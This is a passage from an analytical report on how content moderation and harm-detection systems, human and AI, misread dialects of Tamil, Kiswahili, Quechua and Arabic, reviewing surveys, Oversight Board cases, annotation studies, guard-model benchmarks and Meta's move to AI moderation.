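CDT later studied three other languages. *Moderating Kiswahili Content on Social Media* (Elswah, 2024) covered Kenya and Tanzania, and *Moderating Tamil Content on Social Media* (Bhatia and Elswah, 2025) covered India and Sri Lanka. *Moderating Quechua Content on Social Media* (Thakur) covered a group of Indigenous languages from the Andes. *Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025) then compared all four languages.

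| Language | Survey respondents | Share who said a platform had removed or restricted their content |
|---|---|---|
| Tamil | 147 | 57.8% |
| Quechua | 161 | 42.2% |
| Maghrebi Arabic | 111 | 41.4% |
| Kiswahili | 143 | 22.4% |

These figures are not error rates, because people whose posts really broke the rules would also have answered yes. Kiswahili speakers gave their own rule-breaking as a main reason for removals. All the respondents were frequent social media users, and the Quechua survey used a convenience sample (people who were easy to reach), so the differences between languages may partly reflect who took part.

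The Kiswahili study found the closest parallel to Arabic. Outsourcing companies in Nairobi hired almost only Kenyans to review posts from across East Africa. *Shoga* can mean "friend" in Tanzania but more often means "gay" in Kenya, so a Kenyan moderator could mistake a friendly greeting for an insult. One former moderator told Elswah that the quality analyst they asked for help with Tanzanian posts was also Kenyan. Kiswahili speakers nevertheless reported the fewest removals, so a mismatch between moderators and posts does not always lead to more removals. A moderator who does not understand a post may leave it up.

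Of the 83 Tamil speakers who had lost posts, 55 thought the platform wanted to silence their opinion, and only one thought it did not understand their language. The 55 could be wrong, because the removal of a political post looks like censorship to its author even if the moderator misread it. Such misreadings are possible because, according to a platform's policy representative, software sometimes translated posts into English without identifying the original language for moderators.

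Quechua speakers described the opposite problem. Some posted in Quechua because they believed platforms hardly moderated it, but that also left them exposed to abuse.

### Women and LGBT users

*Our Content Should Be Treated Differently* (Thakur, 2026) examines how a lack of moderation affects Quechua women. Among survey respondents who described the content they had reported to platforms, 27.5% of women and 4.5% of men mentioned sexual content or harassment. One woman who makes videos in Quechua said that platforms filtered abusive words in Spanish and English but not in Quechua.

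A moderator gave Thakur one possible reason. The company wrote its rules in English, translated them into Spanish and then asked moderators for Quechua equivalents, which often did not exist. The company was looking for single words, but hate in Quechua tends to take a whole phrase, so moderators had to write a report explaining why a phrase was as serious as a banned Spanish term.

Thakur also used a language model to classify 28,625 comments on videos by six Quechua women, and it flagged 15.3% as abusive. When Thakur counted only Spanish and English comments that the model had classified with high confidence, the figure fell to 5.9%. Even this is a rough estimate, because nearly all the flagged comments were in a category called "misogynistic threats", and most of those asked where the woman lived or was at the time. Some of these questions may have been menacing, but people may have asked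 others out of curiosity.

The dataset contained only comments that were still online, so Thakur could not compare removal rates to see whether platforms treat Quechua differently from Spanish.

A Tamil journalist in India described both kinds of error to Bhatia and Elswah. The journalist reported death threats in Tamil, but the platforms found no violation. When the journalist posted a screenshot of other abuse, the platform removed the screenshot and left the original online. The journalist also said platforms sometimes removed misogynist slurs but never caste-based slurs in Tamil, including one that calls women of a particular caste prostitutes.

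Some Tamil users thought this was because American companies' rules did not mention caste. That cannot be the explanation at Meta, at least since 2022, when its hate speech policy listed caste as a protected characteristic. Meta may have failed to recognise the slurs or to act on reports about them.

A platform's rules can also restrict women even when everyone understands the post. TikTok moderators told Elswah and colleagues that they would remove a video of a woman in short sleeves if it came from a Gulf country but allow the same video from Tunisia. More accurate labels would only make TikTok enforce this rule more consistently.

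The Oversight Board's case about *zamel* and other reclaimed words shows how hard it can be to find the cause of an error. Five moderators reviewed the post, and three wrongly decided that it was hate speech:

| Review | What prompted it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A report for nudity or sexual activity | Left up |
| 2 | A report for sexual solicitation | Removed as hate speech |
| 3 | The user's appeal | Restored |
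| 4 | A report for hate speech | Removed |
| 5 | The user's second appeal | Removal upheld |

Meta could not explain the mistakes to the Oversight Board because it did not require moderators to record their reasons. The moderators may have read a word differently, missed the caption or misunderstood the exception for reclaimed slurs. Meta restored the post only because an employee happened to notice the removal and asked an internal team to look at it. The Board pointed out that employees are much less likely to notice posts that are not in English or that come from groups with few members at Meta.

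Meta's instructions may have contributed to the errors. Meta explains in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Post Containing Pictures of Derogatory Words* that moderators should also allow a slur when someone uses it in another sense, but should lean towards treating the post as a violation when the context is unclear. So a moderator who understood every word could still remove a reclaimed slur. The Board recommended translating the internal guidance into Arabic, but Meta refused, arguing that a single English version kept decisions consistent and that all its reviewers were fluent in English.

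LGBT users also face abuse that platforms miss. In the Tamil study, LGBT people and members of oppressed castes said they had reported well-known slurs and received no response.

### Journalists and records of conflict

Tamil journalists and archivists gave CDT the most detailed accounts of lost records. Many of the posts they lost mentioned the Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam (LTTE), a separatist group that fought in Sri Lanka's civil war until its defeat in 2009. Some governments and platforms classify it as a terrorist organisation. Several people told Bhatia and Elswah that Facebook and Instagram had taken down the Tamil Guardian's accounts after the news site reported on the group.

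One academic lost posts showing newspaper clippings and posters from the 1980s. Such posts can matter more to Tamils than to people whose archives are intact, because a fire in 1981 destroyed the Jaffna Library in northern Sri Lanka and its 97,000 volumes. Tamils have since built archives online. Some people now blur symbols or crop documents before posting them, which may keep the post online but makes it a poorer record.

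These removals probably had little to do with misunderstanding Tamil. A moderator who could read a 1980s poster might still have removed it because it supported the LTTE. Another interviewee said that platforms removed photographs of shopfronts showing the name Prabhakaran, which is common among Tamils but was also the name of the LTTE's leader. That looks like a misreading, but a simple filter for banned names could have made it without being trained on labels. A third interviewee said that a platform removed a friend's photograph of people holding gloriosa lilies, a flower associated with Tamil nationalism.

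Amarasingam and Nandakumar (2021), in *Social Media Platforms are Silencing Social Movements*, mention complaints that platforms had deleted evidence of chemical weapons attacks in Syria and posts about the violence in Sheikh Jarrah, a neighbourhood of East Jerusalem. They add that platforms seemed to have removed some content by accident and soon restored it. Nandakumar is an editor at the Tamil Guardian, so he has first-hand knowledge but also a stake in the dispute. The article gives no count of the deleted records or of the removals that involved a misread language or dialect.

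### What people who build the tools say

Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025), in *Think Outside the Data*, interviewed 22 AI experts who worked on detecting harmful content or building language tools. They specialised in Tamil and other Indian languages, Swahili (Kiswahili), Maghrebi Arabic, and Quechua. Fifteen spoke one of the four main languages natively, 12 worked or studied at universities, and four worked in trust and safety at Meta, OpenAI or TikTok.

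The experts said that companies had always spent too little on annotation in countries that brought in little profit. University researchers were also short of money. They often relied on undergraduates to label abusive posts and could not offer them mental health support. A Quechua researcher depended on volunteers, who took months to label even part of a dataset.

To save money, some researchers used automated tools to choose which posts people should label, but this can leave gaps in the data. One Swahili researcher explained that Americans use "dawg" for a friend, but calling someone the word is disrespectful in Kenya. If a tool built around American usage scores a Kenyan insult as harmless, an annotator who would recognise the insult may never see the post.

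Poor language identification wastes some of the remaining budget. Tamil researchers had to check by hand whether posts were in the right language, because software confused Tamil-English posts with Kannada-English or Telugu-English ones. Other tools confused Arabic with Persian and Urdu, which use similar scripts. A practitioner said one company had Kenyan moderators annotate Swahili dialects they did not understand. It often failed to find suitable people because software could not identify the language correctly.

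The experts also disagreed with companies about what counts as hate speech. A Kenyan researcher's team labelled posts that set "us" against "them" as ethnic hatred. The team inferred that Twitter had a narrower definition because it left such posts up, though Twitter may instead have failed to detect them. A Tamil researcher worked with women who had experienced sexual harassment, and they recognised comments such as "you are my sweetheart" as part of a pattern of abuse. The researcher expected the mostly male gig workers companies hire to call the same comments harmless. Both groups would understand the words, so matching annotators by dialect would not settle the disagreement.

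This evidence supports the claim that poor working conditions produce poor labels, but Shahid and colleagues did not measure how many labels were wrong. Their study is also not fully independent of CDT's work, since it covers the same four languages and Elswah was involved in both.

### Other causes of wrongful moderation

None of these sources measured how often platforms wrongly removed posts in a particular dialect. CDT's surveys have known sample sizes but record what people experienced and believed. Thakur's comments are a measured sample of possible abuse that stayed online. The Oversight Board had access to Meta's account of its decisions, but it examined only one post, which Meta had already accepted it should not have removed. Most of the other accounts come from campaigners, affected users or former employees. These accounts can show that a problem exists, but not how common it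 is or how much of it comes from labels.

Some errors may come from a platform's rules rather than its labels. The Oversight Board urged Meta to end its blanket ban on *shaheed*, an Arabic word usually translated as "martyr". According to Webjosh's *Meta’s oversight board urges Facebook, Instagram to lift ban on ‘shaheed’*, the Board found that Meta's approach "disproportionately restricts free expression". Under a ban like this, a moderator may have to remove a post even when they understand that it is harmless.

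Legal lists of banned organisations have a similar effect. A former Meta employee told Elswah that the company had built its list by combining those of the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, and attributed the bias in Meta's list to these sources.

Companies may also employ too few moderators. One former platform employee recalled that their company had only two Arabic-speaking moderators during the Arab Spring, the wave of uprisings that began in late 2010. In CDT's more recent studies, moderators had to handle 700 to 1,000 items a day or risk losing income, a pace at which even native speakers will make mistakes.

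Government requests are harder to detect. The Sri Lankan Tamils who lost posts did not know whether the government had requested the removals. Elswah and colleagues note that companies publish reports on formal requests, but that governments' informal influence on company policies remains hidden. One former moderator in India said that criticism of the government disappeared in both Tamil and English, and attributed this to bias rather than language.

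Faulty language identification can cause errors directly, by sending a post to a classifier or moderator for the wrong language. It can also produce wrong labels, if the moderator misreads the post and the platform uses that decision for training. Both the language software and the label are then to blame.

Software can also learn a harmful association from ordinary text, even if no annotator mislabels anything. Creators in the Maghreb noticed that Instagram instantly hid comments containing "Allahu Akbar" ("God is the greatest"), which people often say in prayer or to express joy. A Meta practitioner told Shahid and colleagues that Western news reports mostly use the phrase in stories about terrorism, so models trained on them learn to connect the two. This may be why Instagram hid the comments.

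Missed abuse has other causes too. In 2022, the campaign group Global Witness tested Facebook with advertisements containing hate speech. ARTICLE 19's *Kenya* (2022), a statement by another campaign group, reports that Facebook failed to detect it in either Kiswahili or English. Since English has far more training data, a shortage of good Kiswahili labels cannot fully explain the result. In Tanzania, one creator repeatedly reported an account impersonating a relative, without success. A month later, the creator emailed a Meta employee and the account disappeared within two hours, so the company could evidently judge the case once it reached the right person.

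### How to separate the causes

A platform could compare these explanations by having native speakers of each dialect review a random sample of posts it has already ruled on, without knowing what it decided. The reviewers would first explain what each post means and then judge whether it breaks the written rules. The rest of the evidence would come from the platform's records.

| Possible cause | Evidence that would point to it |
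|---|---|
| Wrong training labels | The same classifier makes fewer errors after retraining on labels from native speakers |
| The rule itself | Native speakers understand the post as harmless but agree that the rule bans it |
| Lists of banned organisations | Errors are concentrated in posts that name listed groups, even in well-labelled dialects |
| Too few moderators | The same moderators make fewer errors when they have more time |
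| Government requests | The record shows a request before the removal |
| Faulty language identification | Errors are concentrated in posts that software assigned to the wrong language |

A platform could measure how dialect affects human review by randomly sending 1,000 harmless Tunisian posts to Tunisian moderators and another 1,000 to moderators from other Arab countries. If the Tunisians wrongly removed 80 and the others 120, using Tunisian moderators would prevent 40 of the 120 errors, or one-third. The other 80 would need a different remedy, such as a clearer rule or more review time. The platform could then train the same classifier once on each group's labels and compare how many harmless posts each version removed.

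Outsiders cannot tell how far labels are to blame for moderation errors from the information that platforms publish. For a sample of decisions, they would need to know the dialects of the post and the moderator, the language the software assigned, the rule applied, the moderator's reasons and whether a government had asked for the removal. They would also need to know who labelled the classifier's training data. Some of this information may not exist even inside Meta, since its moderators did not have to record their reasons.

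Elswah and colleagues recommend that platforms at least tell users which rule they broke, whether a person or software made the decision, and whether the software was trained on the language of the post. This would help individuals appeal, but researchers would still need error rates for each dialect and group. In its ruling on reclaimed words, the Oversight Board told Meta that it had to consider how its hate speech enforcement affects particular marginalised groups, not just judge the enforcement as a whole.

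## Language models as annotators and moderators

Language models now do much of the work that human annotators and moderators used to do. They label training data, filter conversations between people and chatbots, and decide whether posts stay online. Each job still uses human labels at some point, so a model can repeat the annotators' misreadings of a dialect and add its own.

| Job | Where people's labels still enter | How a misread dialect would spread |
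|---|---|---|
| Labelling training data | People write the instructions and label a sample to check the model | Every classifier trained on the model's labels can learn the misreading |
| Filtering chatbots | People label test examples and sometimes training examples | Every chatbot that uses the filter can block harmless questions or allow harmful answers in that dialect |
| Moderating posts | Reviewers' decisions serve as the standard for testing the model, and people decide some appeals | The platform can make the same mistake on every post that uses the misread word |

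A single model also makes more uniform mistakes than a group of people. If ten people share a labelling job equally and three of them misread a false friend, about 30% of the posts containing it will get a wrong label. If one model does the whole job, the share could be close to 0% or close to 100%, depending on whether the model has learned the local meaning. A model could therefore do better than a mixed group of annotators, but if it hasn't learned the meaning, no annotator's different answer would draw attention to the errors.

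### Labelling training data

Two studies of Bangla measured how far models' labels differ from people's. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar, 2026) tested 17 models on 5,000 comments from X, Facebook and YouTube, about half of them hateful. Three graduate students had labelled each comment as sexual harassment, offensive, violence, harmful, propaganda or not hateful, and the study kept the majority label.

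Many of the models matched these labels poorly, with F1 scores below 0.45. But the classes overlap, which makes the task harder than deciding whether a comment is hateful. One comment called for a man to be beaten with shoes and thrown out of the Bangladesh Cricket Board. The students labelled it "violence", so a model that chose "offensive" would have been marked wrong, although a platform might remove the comment either way. Scores rose when the researchers reduced the number of classes, and dropping "offensive" helped most.

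The researchers also told each model to label comments as a particular kind of person, such as a woman or a journalist, and then repeated the test with the opposite identity. The share of labels that changed ranged from 0.86% for Qwen 2.5, a small open model, when its identity switched between "female" and "not female", to 31.45% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, when its identity switched between "journalist" and "not journalist". The comments were the same each time, so their meaning did not cause the changes. A developer could avoid the problem by not giving the model an identity.

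Asking a model to explain its label may not expose its mistakes. The models' explanations closely resembled the students' explanations even when the labels were wrong. Hasan and colleagues acknowledge that their similarity measures tend to give high scores, which makes this result less striking.

The researchers rated none of the 17 models "human-like". Their standard was demanding. Top marks for classification required a kappa of at least 0.85, but the native speakers who labelled the Arabic MuDAS comments for sexism had a kappa of only 0.532 with each other. The reported scores are also hard to reconcile. For example, the paper gives DeepSeek R1 Distill 70B an F1 of about 0.44 on comments about gender in one section and above 0.75 in another. The newest models tested, such as o1 and Gemini 2.0, are now well behind the best, so the study is poor evidence of what current models can do.

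The four commercial models that labelled MultiSoc-4D, the Bangla dataset, often defaulted to a few safe labels. The table shows how many comments received each label in the 500-comment sample that people also labelled.

| Label | People | Claude | ChatGPT | Gemini | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 46 | 26 | 9 | 11 | 10 |
| Sarcastic | 35 | 33 | 12 | 2 | 7 |
| Neutral in sentiment | 316 | 173 | 446 | 460 | 470 |
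| Negative in sentiment | 90 | 231 | 23 | 29 | 19 |

Pramanik and colleagues attribute the pattern to their instructions, which told annotators to choose "no", "neutral" or "other" when a comment was unclear. But the human annotators had the same instructions, so the models must have used these defaults more readily. The researchers describe the pattern as common to all four models, but Claude found nearly as many sarcastic comments as the human annotators did and far more negative ones.

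The paper estimates that the models missed about 80% of hateful comments, which does not match these counts. On average, the models labelled 14 comments hateful and people labelled 46, so the models missed at least 70%. The share would be higher if people considered some of those 14 harmless.

Agreement between the four models hid their tendency to miss hateful comments. They nearly always agreed when a comment was "not hateful", but they hardly ever all chose "hateful" for the same comment. A classifier trained on these labels would tend to leave abuse online. GPT-5.6 Terra was too strict when it labelled Arabic comments for sexism, so models don't always err in the same direction.

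The two Bangla studies show that models' labels can be badly skewed in a language with less training data than English. Neither study compared regional varieties, so they don't show that dialect is the cause.

### Filtering what chatbots read and write

A filter, or guard model, rates the harmfulness of a user's request to a chatbot (the prompt), the chatbot's response, or both. The company blocks whatever scores too high. If a filter had learned *zamel* only as a slur, it might block a Yemeni user's question about a wedding song.

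Fatehkia, Altinisik and Sencar (2025), in *FanarGuard*, describe how they built a filter for Arabic and English from more than 468,000 pairs of prompts and responses:

1. They collected safe and unsafe pairs from public English datasets and put them through Google Translate. They avoided language models for this step because those often refuse to translate harmful text.
2. Language models wrote about 22,000 questions on subjects such as polygamy, inheritance and leaving Islam. Other models answered them, sometimes with instructions to respect Arab and Middle Eastern norms and sometimes with instructions to reflect Western ones. The researchers translated these pairs into Arabic too.
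3. A panel of language models scored each pair from 1 to 5 for harmlessness, and many pairs also for how well they fitted Arab cultural norms. The panel scored a pair in one language, and the researchers gave the same score to its translation.
4. The researchers discarded many of the high-scoring pairs to balance the data, then trained smaller models to predict the scores.

No person checked the panel's scores for the training pairs, though three annotators checked a sample of translations and three rated responses for a test of cultural fit. Responses that users of an Arabic chatbot had flagged as offensive also helped the researchers choose topics.

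The translations were mostly accurate, with an average rating of 4.49 out of 5 for about 200 pairs. In the worst case, Google Translate translated "euthanasia" as "medical abortion". Because the researchers copied scores between languages, such a mistake can give a response on one subject the score for a response on another. Fatehkia and colleagues conclude that translation has a limited effect, which seems reasonable for errors of this kind.

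But even a perfect translation would leave out much of what makes dialects difficult. Google Translate normally produces MSA, so the training data will contain few local slurs, dialect spellings or messages in Arabizi. An English insult is unlikely to be translated as *zamel*, and the word certainly won't appear in the translation of an English sentence about singing. The filter would have to rely on what its underlying language model had already learned about these words.

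Fatehkia and colleagues deliberately ignored differences between Arab communities and focused on norms widely shared in the region. This makes the task manageable but can disadvantage minorities. Homosexuality was one of the topics, and the panel's instructions assigned the lowest cultural-fit score to responses that promoted views in conflict with core religious or cultural values. A supportive answer to a gay user could therefore score badly even if the filter made no language errors. Developers can set separate thresholds for safety and culture, but the safety scoring instructions also mentioned Arab culture and Islamic values.

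Translated training data is still much better than none. On public safety tests, the English-centred filter WildGuard had an average F1 of 0.86 in English and 0.57 in Arabic. The two-billion-parameter version of FanarGuard, which was trained on translated data, scored 0.84 in English and 0.82 in Arabic. But the Arabic tests were also translated from English, so they could not show how the filter handles dialect.

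On the test of cultural fit, the best version of the FanarGuard filter differed from the average rating of three annotators by 0.79 points, about the same as the 0.80-point difference between an annotator's rating and the average of the other two. The comparison slightly favours the filter, because an average of three ratings is a more stable target than an average of two. On a measure of consistency where 1 is perfect, the filter scored 0.54 and the annotators 0.64.

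### Testing filters on prompts in dialect

Zaghouani, Biswas and colleagues (2026) avoided translation in *ArabicDialectSafety* by having annotators write 24,051 prompts in MSA and five dialects. The prompts covered seven subjects: self-harm, harming others, harassment, fraud, bullying, hate speech and adult content. Regional teams wrote harmful prompts and some harmless ones, and checked each other's work. Agreement (kappa) was 0.88 on whether a prompt was safe and 0.81 on its subject. Agreement this high is easier to reach on prompts written to be clear examples than on real posts. The teams also did not fully match the dialects, since the Syrian team handled the Palestinian prompts.

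The researchers used 70% of the prompts to fine-tune MARBERTv2, a language model already trained on about a billion tweets in Arabic dialects. The table shows the model's results on the test set.

| Variety | Prompts in the whole dataset | Safe or unsafe: macro-F1 | Subject: accuracy | Subject: macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSA | 11,619 | 0.96 | 93% | 0.91 |
| Syrian | 5,190 | 0.96 | 90% | 0.91 |
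| Moroccan | 2,393 | 0.85 | 81% | 0.69 |
| Egyptian | 2,264 | 0.96 | 95% | 0.92 |
| Palestinian | 1,601 | 0.97 | 88% | 0.84 |
| Algerian | 984 | 0.95 | 81% | 0.80 |

Dialect appears to make almost no difference to whether the model can recognise an unsafe prompt, except in Moroccan, but some of the high scores come from an easy test. In Algerian and Palestinian, every prompt about adult content was safe and every other prompt was unsafe, so a classifier could label them all correctly from the subject alone, without identifying what the user wanted. All the safe Egyptian prompts were about adult content too. Even a simple program that counted words and strings of letters had a macro-F1 of 0.93 across the whole test set.

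Moroccan, Syrian and MSA are the fairest varieties to compare because their safe and unsafe prompts both dealt with self-harm, harming others and harassment. Syrian matched MSA, so a dialect need not be harder than the standard language. Moroccan scored 0.11 lower than both. It had fewer training examples than Syrian, but Zaghouani and colleagues suspect the gap arose because the underlying language model was pretrained on too little Maghrebi Arabic.

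The Moroccan score of 0.69 for identifying the subject probably exaggerates the gap. The model identified the subject correctly in 81% of Moroccan prompts, the same as for Algerian. The Moroccan data had no prompts about adult content. If the calculation still included that subject with a score of zero, an average of 0.80 over the other six would fall to 0.69.

Telling the model the dialect barely helped. Its macro-F1 for classifying prompts as safe or unsafe was 0.95 with or without a dialect tag, and the tag raised its score for classifying them by subject only from 0.89 to 0.90. A prompt's wording may already indicate the dialect, and a tag doesn't supply the meaning of words the model has never learned.

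Zaghouani and colleagues also sent 500 of the prompts to seven chatbots and used GPT-5.2 to judge the responses. It labelled 60 of the 3,500 responses unsafe, with rates ranging from 0.2% to 4.6% across the chatbots. A person then relabelled 242 responses and disagreed with GPT-5.2 on 54. GPT-5.2 tended to miss unsafe responses, so the true rates are probably higher.

### The same request in six varieties

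If prompts in different dialects ask for different things, researchers cannot tell whether a difference in results comes from the dialect or the request. In *SalamahBench*, Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by using the same 8,270 harmful prompts in MSA and five dialects. They took the prompts from existing datasets, had two language models and then people check that they were harmful, and used Gemini 3.5 Flash to translate them from MSA. Native speakers checked only 120 of the translations, all Egyptian, and rated them 4.85 out of 5 on average, so the quality of the Moroccan, Saudi, Syrian and Lebanese versions is less certain.

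The researchers sent the prompts to three Arabic chatbots and used a guard model, Qwen3Guard, to classify the responses. The table shows the percentage that Qwen3Guard labeled unsafe or doubtful, averaged over 11 kinds of harm.

| Variety of the prompt | ALLaM | Fanar | Karnak |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSA | 7.4 | 11.4 | 21.5 |
| Egyptian | 5.8 | 12.9 | 24.8 |
| Lebanese | 6.4 | 13.6 | 26.6 |
| Moroccan | 8.3 | 12.5 | 25.9 |
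| Saudi | 6.2 | 12.9 | 24.1 |
| Syrian | 6.6 | 12.7 | 25.7 |

The choice of chatbot affected safety far more than the dialect did. ALLaM was slightly safer in Saudi and Egyptian Arabic than in MSA, and its average change across the five dialects was too small to distinguish from zero. Fanar became a little less safe in dialect, and Karnak's safety dropped somewhat more.

Qwen 3.8, a multilingual model, was the safest of the four, but its rate of unsafe responses had a larger relative increase, from 1.3% in MSA to between 3.4% and 5.9% in the dialects. Much of the increase came from requests involving intellectual property, such as breaches of copyright. The rate for these requests rose from 3.0% to between 17.5% and 33.1%, while the rate for prompts about privacy hardly changed. An average over all kinds of harm would not have shown either result.

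All these figures depend on the guard model. Abdelnasser and colleagues had two experts label 1,440 responses, with a third settling disagreements, and compared three guard models' labels with the experts'. Qwen3Guard caught 89% of the unsafe responses, Llama Guard 4 caught 23%, and PolyGuard caught 7%. A majority vote of the three caught only 28.5%, because the two weaker models could outvote the best one.

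On a smaller set of 120 responses, FanarGuard caught 7 of the 24 unsafe ones. It classified about 84% of the responses correctly, compared with about 80% for a filter that called everything safe. The sample is too small for a precise estimate, and a stricter threshold might have caught more unsafe responses. Still, FanarGuard did much worse than its scores on translated tests would suggest.

SalamahBench reveals little about how guard models handle dialect, because 98.5% of the chatbot answers they judged were in Modern Standard Arabic, whichever variety the prompt was in. The benchmark also contains only harmful prompts, so it can show whether a chatbot gives dangerous answers to people who write in Lebanese Arabic, but not whether it refuses their harmless questions.

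### Meta's move from reviewers to AI

In March 2026, Meta announced that it would use more advanced AI systems to moderate posts across its apps. In November, several unnamed employees told the Guardian that the change had come with mass layoffs of content reviewers. Heer (2026), in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*, quotes the newspaper's report that "skeleton teams" remained, some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff.

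According to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Employees Tell Guardian AI Moderation Mistakes Can Happen at Greater Scale* (2026), Meta employees said that the company's AI moderation systems struggled with nuance, especially in languages other than English, and often removed posts that should have stayed up. One employee had tried several times to raise a problem with a moderation team and found that the whole team had gone. Fewer staff would make errors harder to correct in any language.

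Meta rejected the criticism. In a statement reproduced in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), the company said that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10% more violations. It added that people could appeal.

The employees know the systems firsthand, but they gave no error rates, and people whose colleagues have lost their jobs may judge the replacement harshly. Meta has figures, but it also has an interest in defending its decision. Some of Meta's recent errors, such as the removal of posts about the "No Kings" protests, have no apparent link to language. Wallace (2026) reports in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway* that Meta also blamed errors in its systems for restrictions on a Florida Senate candidate.

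Human moderators spend their days looking at disturbing material, and some suffer lasting psychological harm. A model can take over part of that work and is not affected by fatigue after several hundred posts. This is also a good argument for automation, and it does not depend on accuracy.

### What an average leaves out

Both sides could be right, because a 13% improvement overall can occur alongside much worse results in one dialect. In the following example, 2% of decisions concern posts in one dialect, and human reviewers get 5% of all their decisions wrong.

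| Posts | Decisions | Mistakes by human reviewers | Mistakes by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the dialect | 2,000 | 100 (5%) | 200 (10%) |
| All others | 98,000 | 4,900 (5%) | 4,150 (4.2%) |
| Total | 100,000 | 5,000 | 4,350 |

The AI makes 13% fewer mistakes in total, but twice as many on posts in the dialect. If human reviewers from another country instead misread the dialect and made mistakes on 20% of its posts, an AI system with an error rate of 10% would make half as many. Meta's statement to the Guardian doesn't break down mistakes by language, let alone by dialect, so it is consistent with both cases.

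The average also combines different kinds of mistakes. A system that leaves more threats online in Yemeni Arabic but removes fewer harmless jokes in English could score better overall. Finding 10% more violations helps people facing abuse only if the extra violations include abuse in their dialect.

The result also depends on who decides what counts as a mistake. Meta checks its new systems against its most experienced reviewers, who may misread the dialect too.

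Even a real improvement in every dialect would not guarantee fewer wrongful removals. If the 13% is a reduction in the share of decisions that are wrong, a system that makes 15% more decisions than the people it replaced will make about as many mistakes as they did, and one that makes twice as many decisions will make 74% more mistakes.

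## Ways to get better labels, and what they cost

Bergman and Diab make eight recommendations for building datasets in languages with many varieties, which form one process from choosing the posts to looking after the annotators. Bergman and Diab followed much of this process in their own study but did not compare labels made with and without it, so the evidence for each step comes mostly from elsewhere.

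| Step | Error it should prevent | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Representative sampling | Blind spots for dialects and subjects missing from the data | Tested for several languages, including Arabic |
| Localised training materials | Misapplied rules | Examples of use, but no comparison |
| Representative annotators | Misread words and context | Partly tested, with mixed results |
| Proficiency tests by variety | Hiring people who overrate their knowledge | Indirect |
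| Routing by dialect | Posts reaching people who cannot follow them | Parts tested separately |
| Re-routing | Mistakes made by the routing system | No direct test |
| Audits with several experts | Wrong labels that survive the earlier steps | Tested on translation |
| Support for annotators | Psychological harm and exhaustion | No test of its effect on labels |

### Choosing posts and writing instructions

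A dataset should contain the dialects, spellings and subjects that the finished system will handle, and its makers should update it as events change. In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied the effect of unrepresentative test data by running existing hate speech detectors on 20,000 random tweets in each of eight languages, all from one day in 2022. They measured average precision, which is high when a detector ranks hateful posts above the rest. For Arabic, the widely used Perspective API did best on the random tweets but scored only 10.2%, compared with 18.7% on the datasets researchers usually use.

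Part of that drop occurs because the score depends on how common hate is in the test data. A detector that ranked posts at random would score roughly the share of posts that are hateful, which was below 2% for the random tweets. Hate is just as rare on a real platform, so the lower figure is the better guide to how the detector would perform there.

Random sampling suits testing better than training. *NaijaHate* (2024) found that 0.16% of Nigerian tweets were hateful, so 10,000 random tweets would contain about 16 hateful ones, too few to train a classifier. Active learning, in which a model picks the posts that people should label next, gave better results in the study than stratified sampling, which draws posts from predefined groups. But a model that cannot recognise an insult in some dialect may never pick a post containing it.

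A representative sample also needs suitable annotators. Three people labelled every Arabic tweet in *HateDay*, and Tonneau and colleagues chose them to be as varied in origin as possible. If the three came from different countries, a tweet in a strongly local dialect had at most one native reader, and the other two could outvote that person.

Bergman and Diab translated some of the training materials and the labelling screen into Arabic varieties. After testing the questions on experts, they replaced the English abbreviation "MSA" with the Arabic name for the standard language, *fusha*. *LQM* (2026), a study of machine translation, gave annotators examples tailored to seven dialects. A pilot found errors that fitted none of the study's categories, so the researchers added a comment box for reporting them.

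### Finding and testing annotators

Bergman and Diab want annotators who represent the people whose posts they label, and who have passed a test in the relevant variety. Many ready-made Arabic tests cover only Modern Standard Arabic, so someone could pass one and still misread a Yemeni joke. Asking people which dialects they know is no substitute for a test, since their answers predicted little in Abu Farha and Magdy's sarcasm study. A useful test would include false friends and local political references, with a separate pass mark for each variety.

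Practice rounds show whether annotators apply the rules the same way. In *HateDay*, annotators labelled sets of 100 posts until their agreement, corrected for chance, reached 0.7. Annotators who share a misreading could also reach that score.

*NADI 2024* (2024), a paper on a dialect identification competition, reports the cost of hiring speakers of many dialects. The organisers recruited three people from each of ten countries to judge whether someone from their country could have written each of 1,120 tweets, and to rate how dialectal the tweets were. The annotators completed a trial task and received feedback after every batch. The work cost about $1,700 in total, or roughly five cents per person per tweet. Labelling hate speech would probably cost more because it is slower and more distressing. Recruitment was also a constraint, because the organisers could find annotators in only ten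 of the 14 countries the tweets came from.

### Routing posts by dialect

Routing means sending each post to people able to judge it. The simplest version identifies the dialect of every post, which is difficult and puts heavy demands on scarce annotators. In their 2024 study of agreement, Keleg and colleagues proposed a cheaper procedure:

1. Software scores each post's level of dialectness from 0 (MSA) to 1.
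2. Posts with a low score go to any Arabic speaker.
3. Software identifies the dialect of the remaining posts.
4. Those posts go to native speakers of that dialect.

The saving depends on where the posts come from. In the study by Keleg and colleagues, about 63% of the deleted Al Jazeera comments scored below 0.1, the range where they expect MSA, but only 10% of the YouTube comments did. They did not run the procedure. They showed that annotators agree less on dialectal texts, and reasoned that software should identify strongly dialectal texts more easily because people do.

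Suppose a company has 10,000 posts to label once each, of which 6,000 are close to MSA and 4,000 are clearly dialectal. Suppose also that annotators mislabel 5% of the posts they understand fully and 20% of the posts in someone else's dialect. If the company assigns posts at random and one dialectal post in five reaches a native speaker of its dialect, annotators mislabel 17% of the dialectal posts.

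Now suppose the company uses routing, but the software scores 10% of the dialectal posts too low and sends them to any annotator. It identifies the right dialect for 70% of the other 3,600.

| Method | Posts sent to dialect queues | Wrong labels on near-standard posts | Wrong labels on dialectal posts | Total wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | 0 | 300 | 680 | 980 |
| Routing without mistakes | 4,000 | 300 | 200 | 500 |
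| Routing with mistakes | 3,600 | 300 | 410 | 710 |

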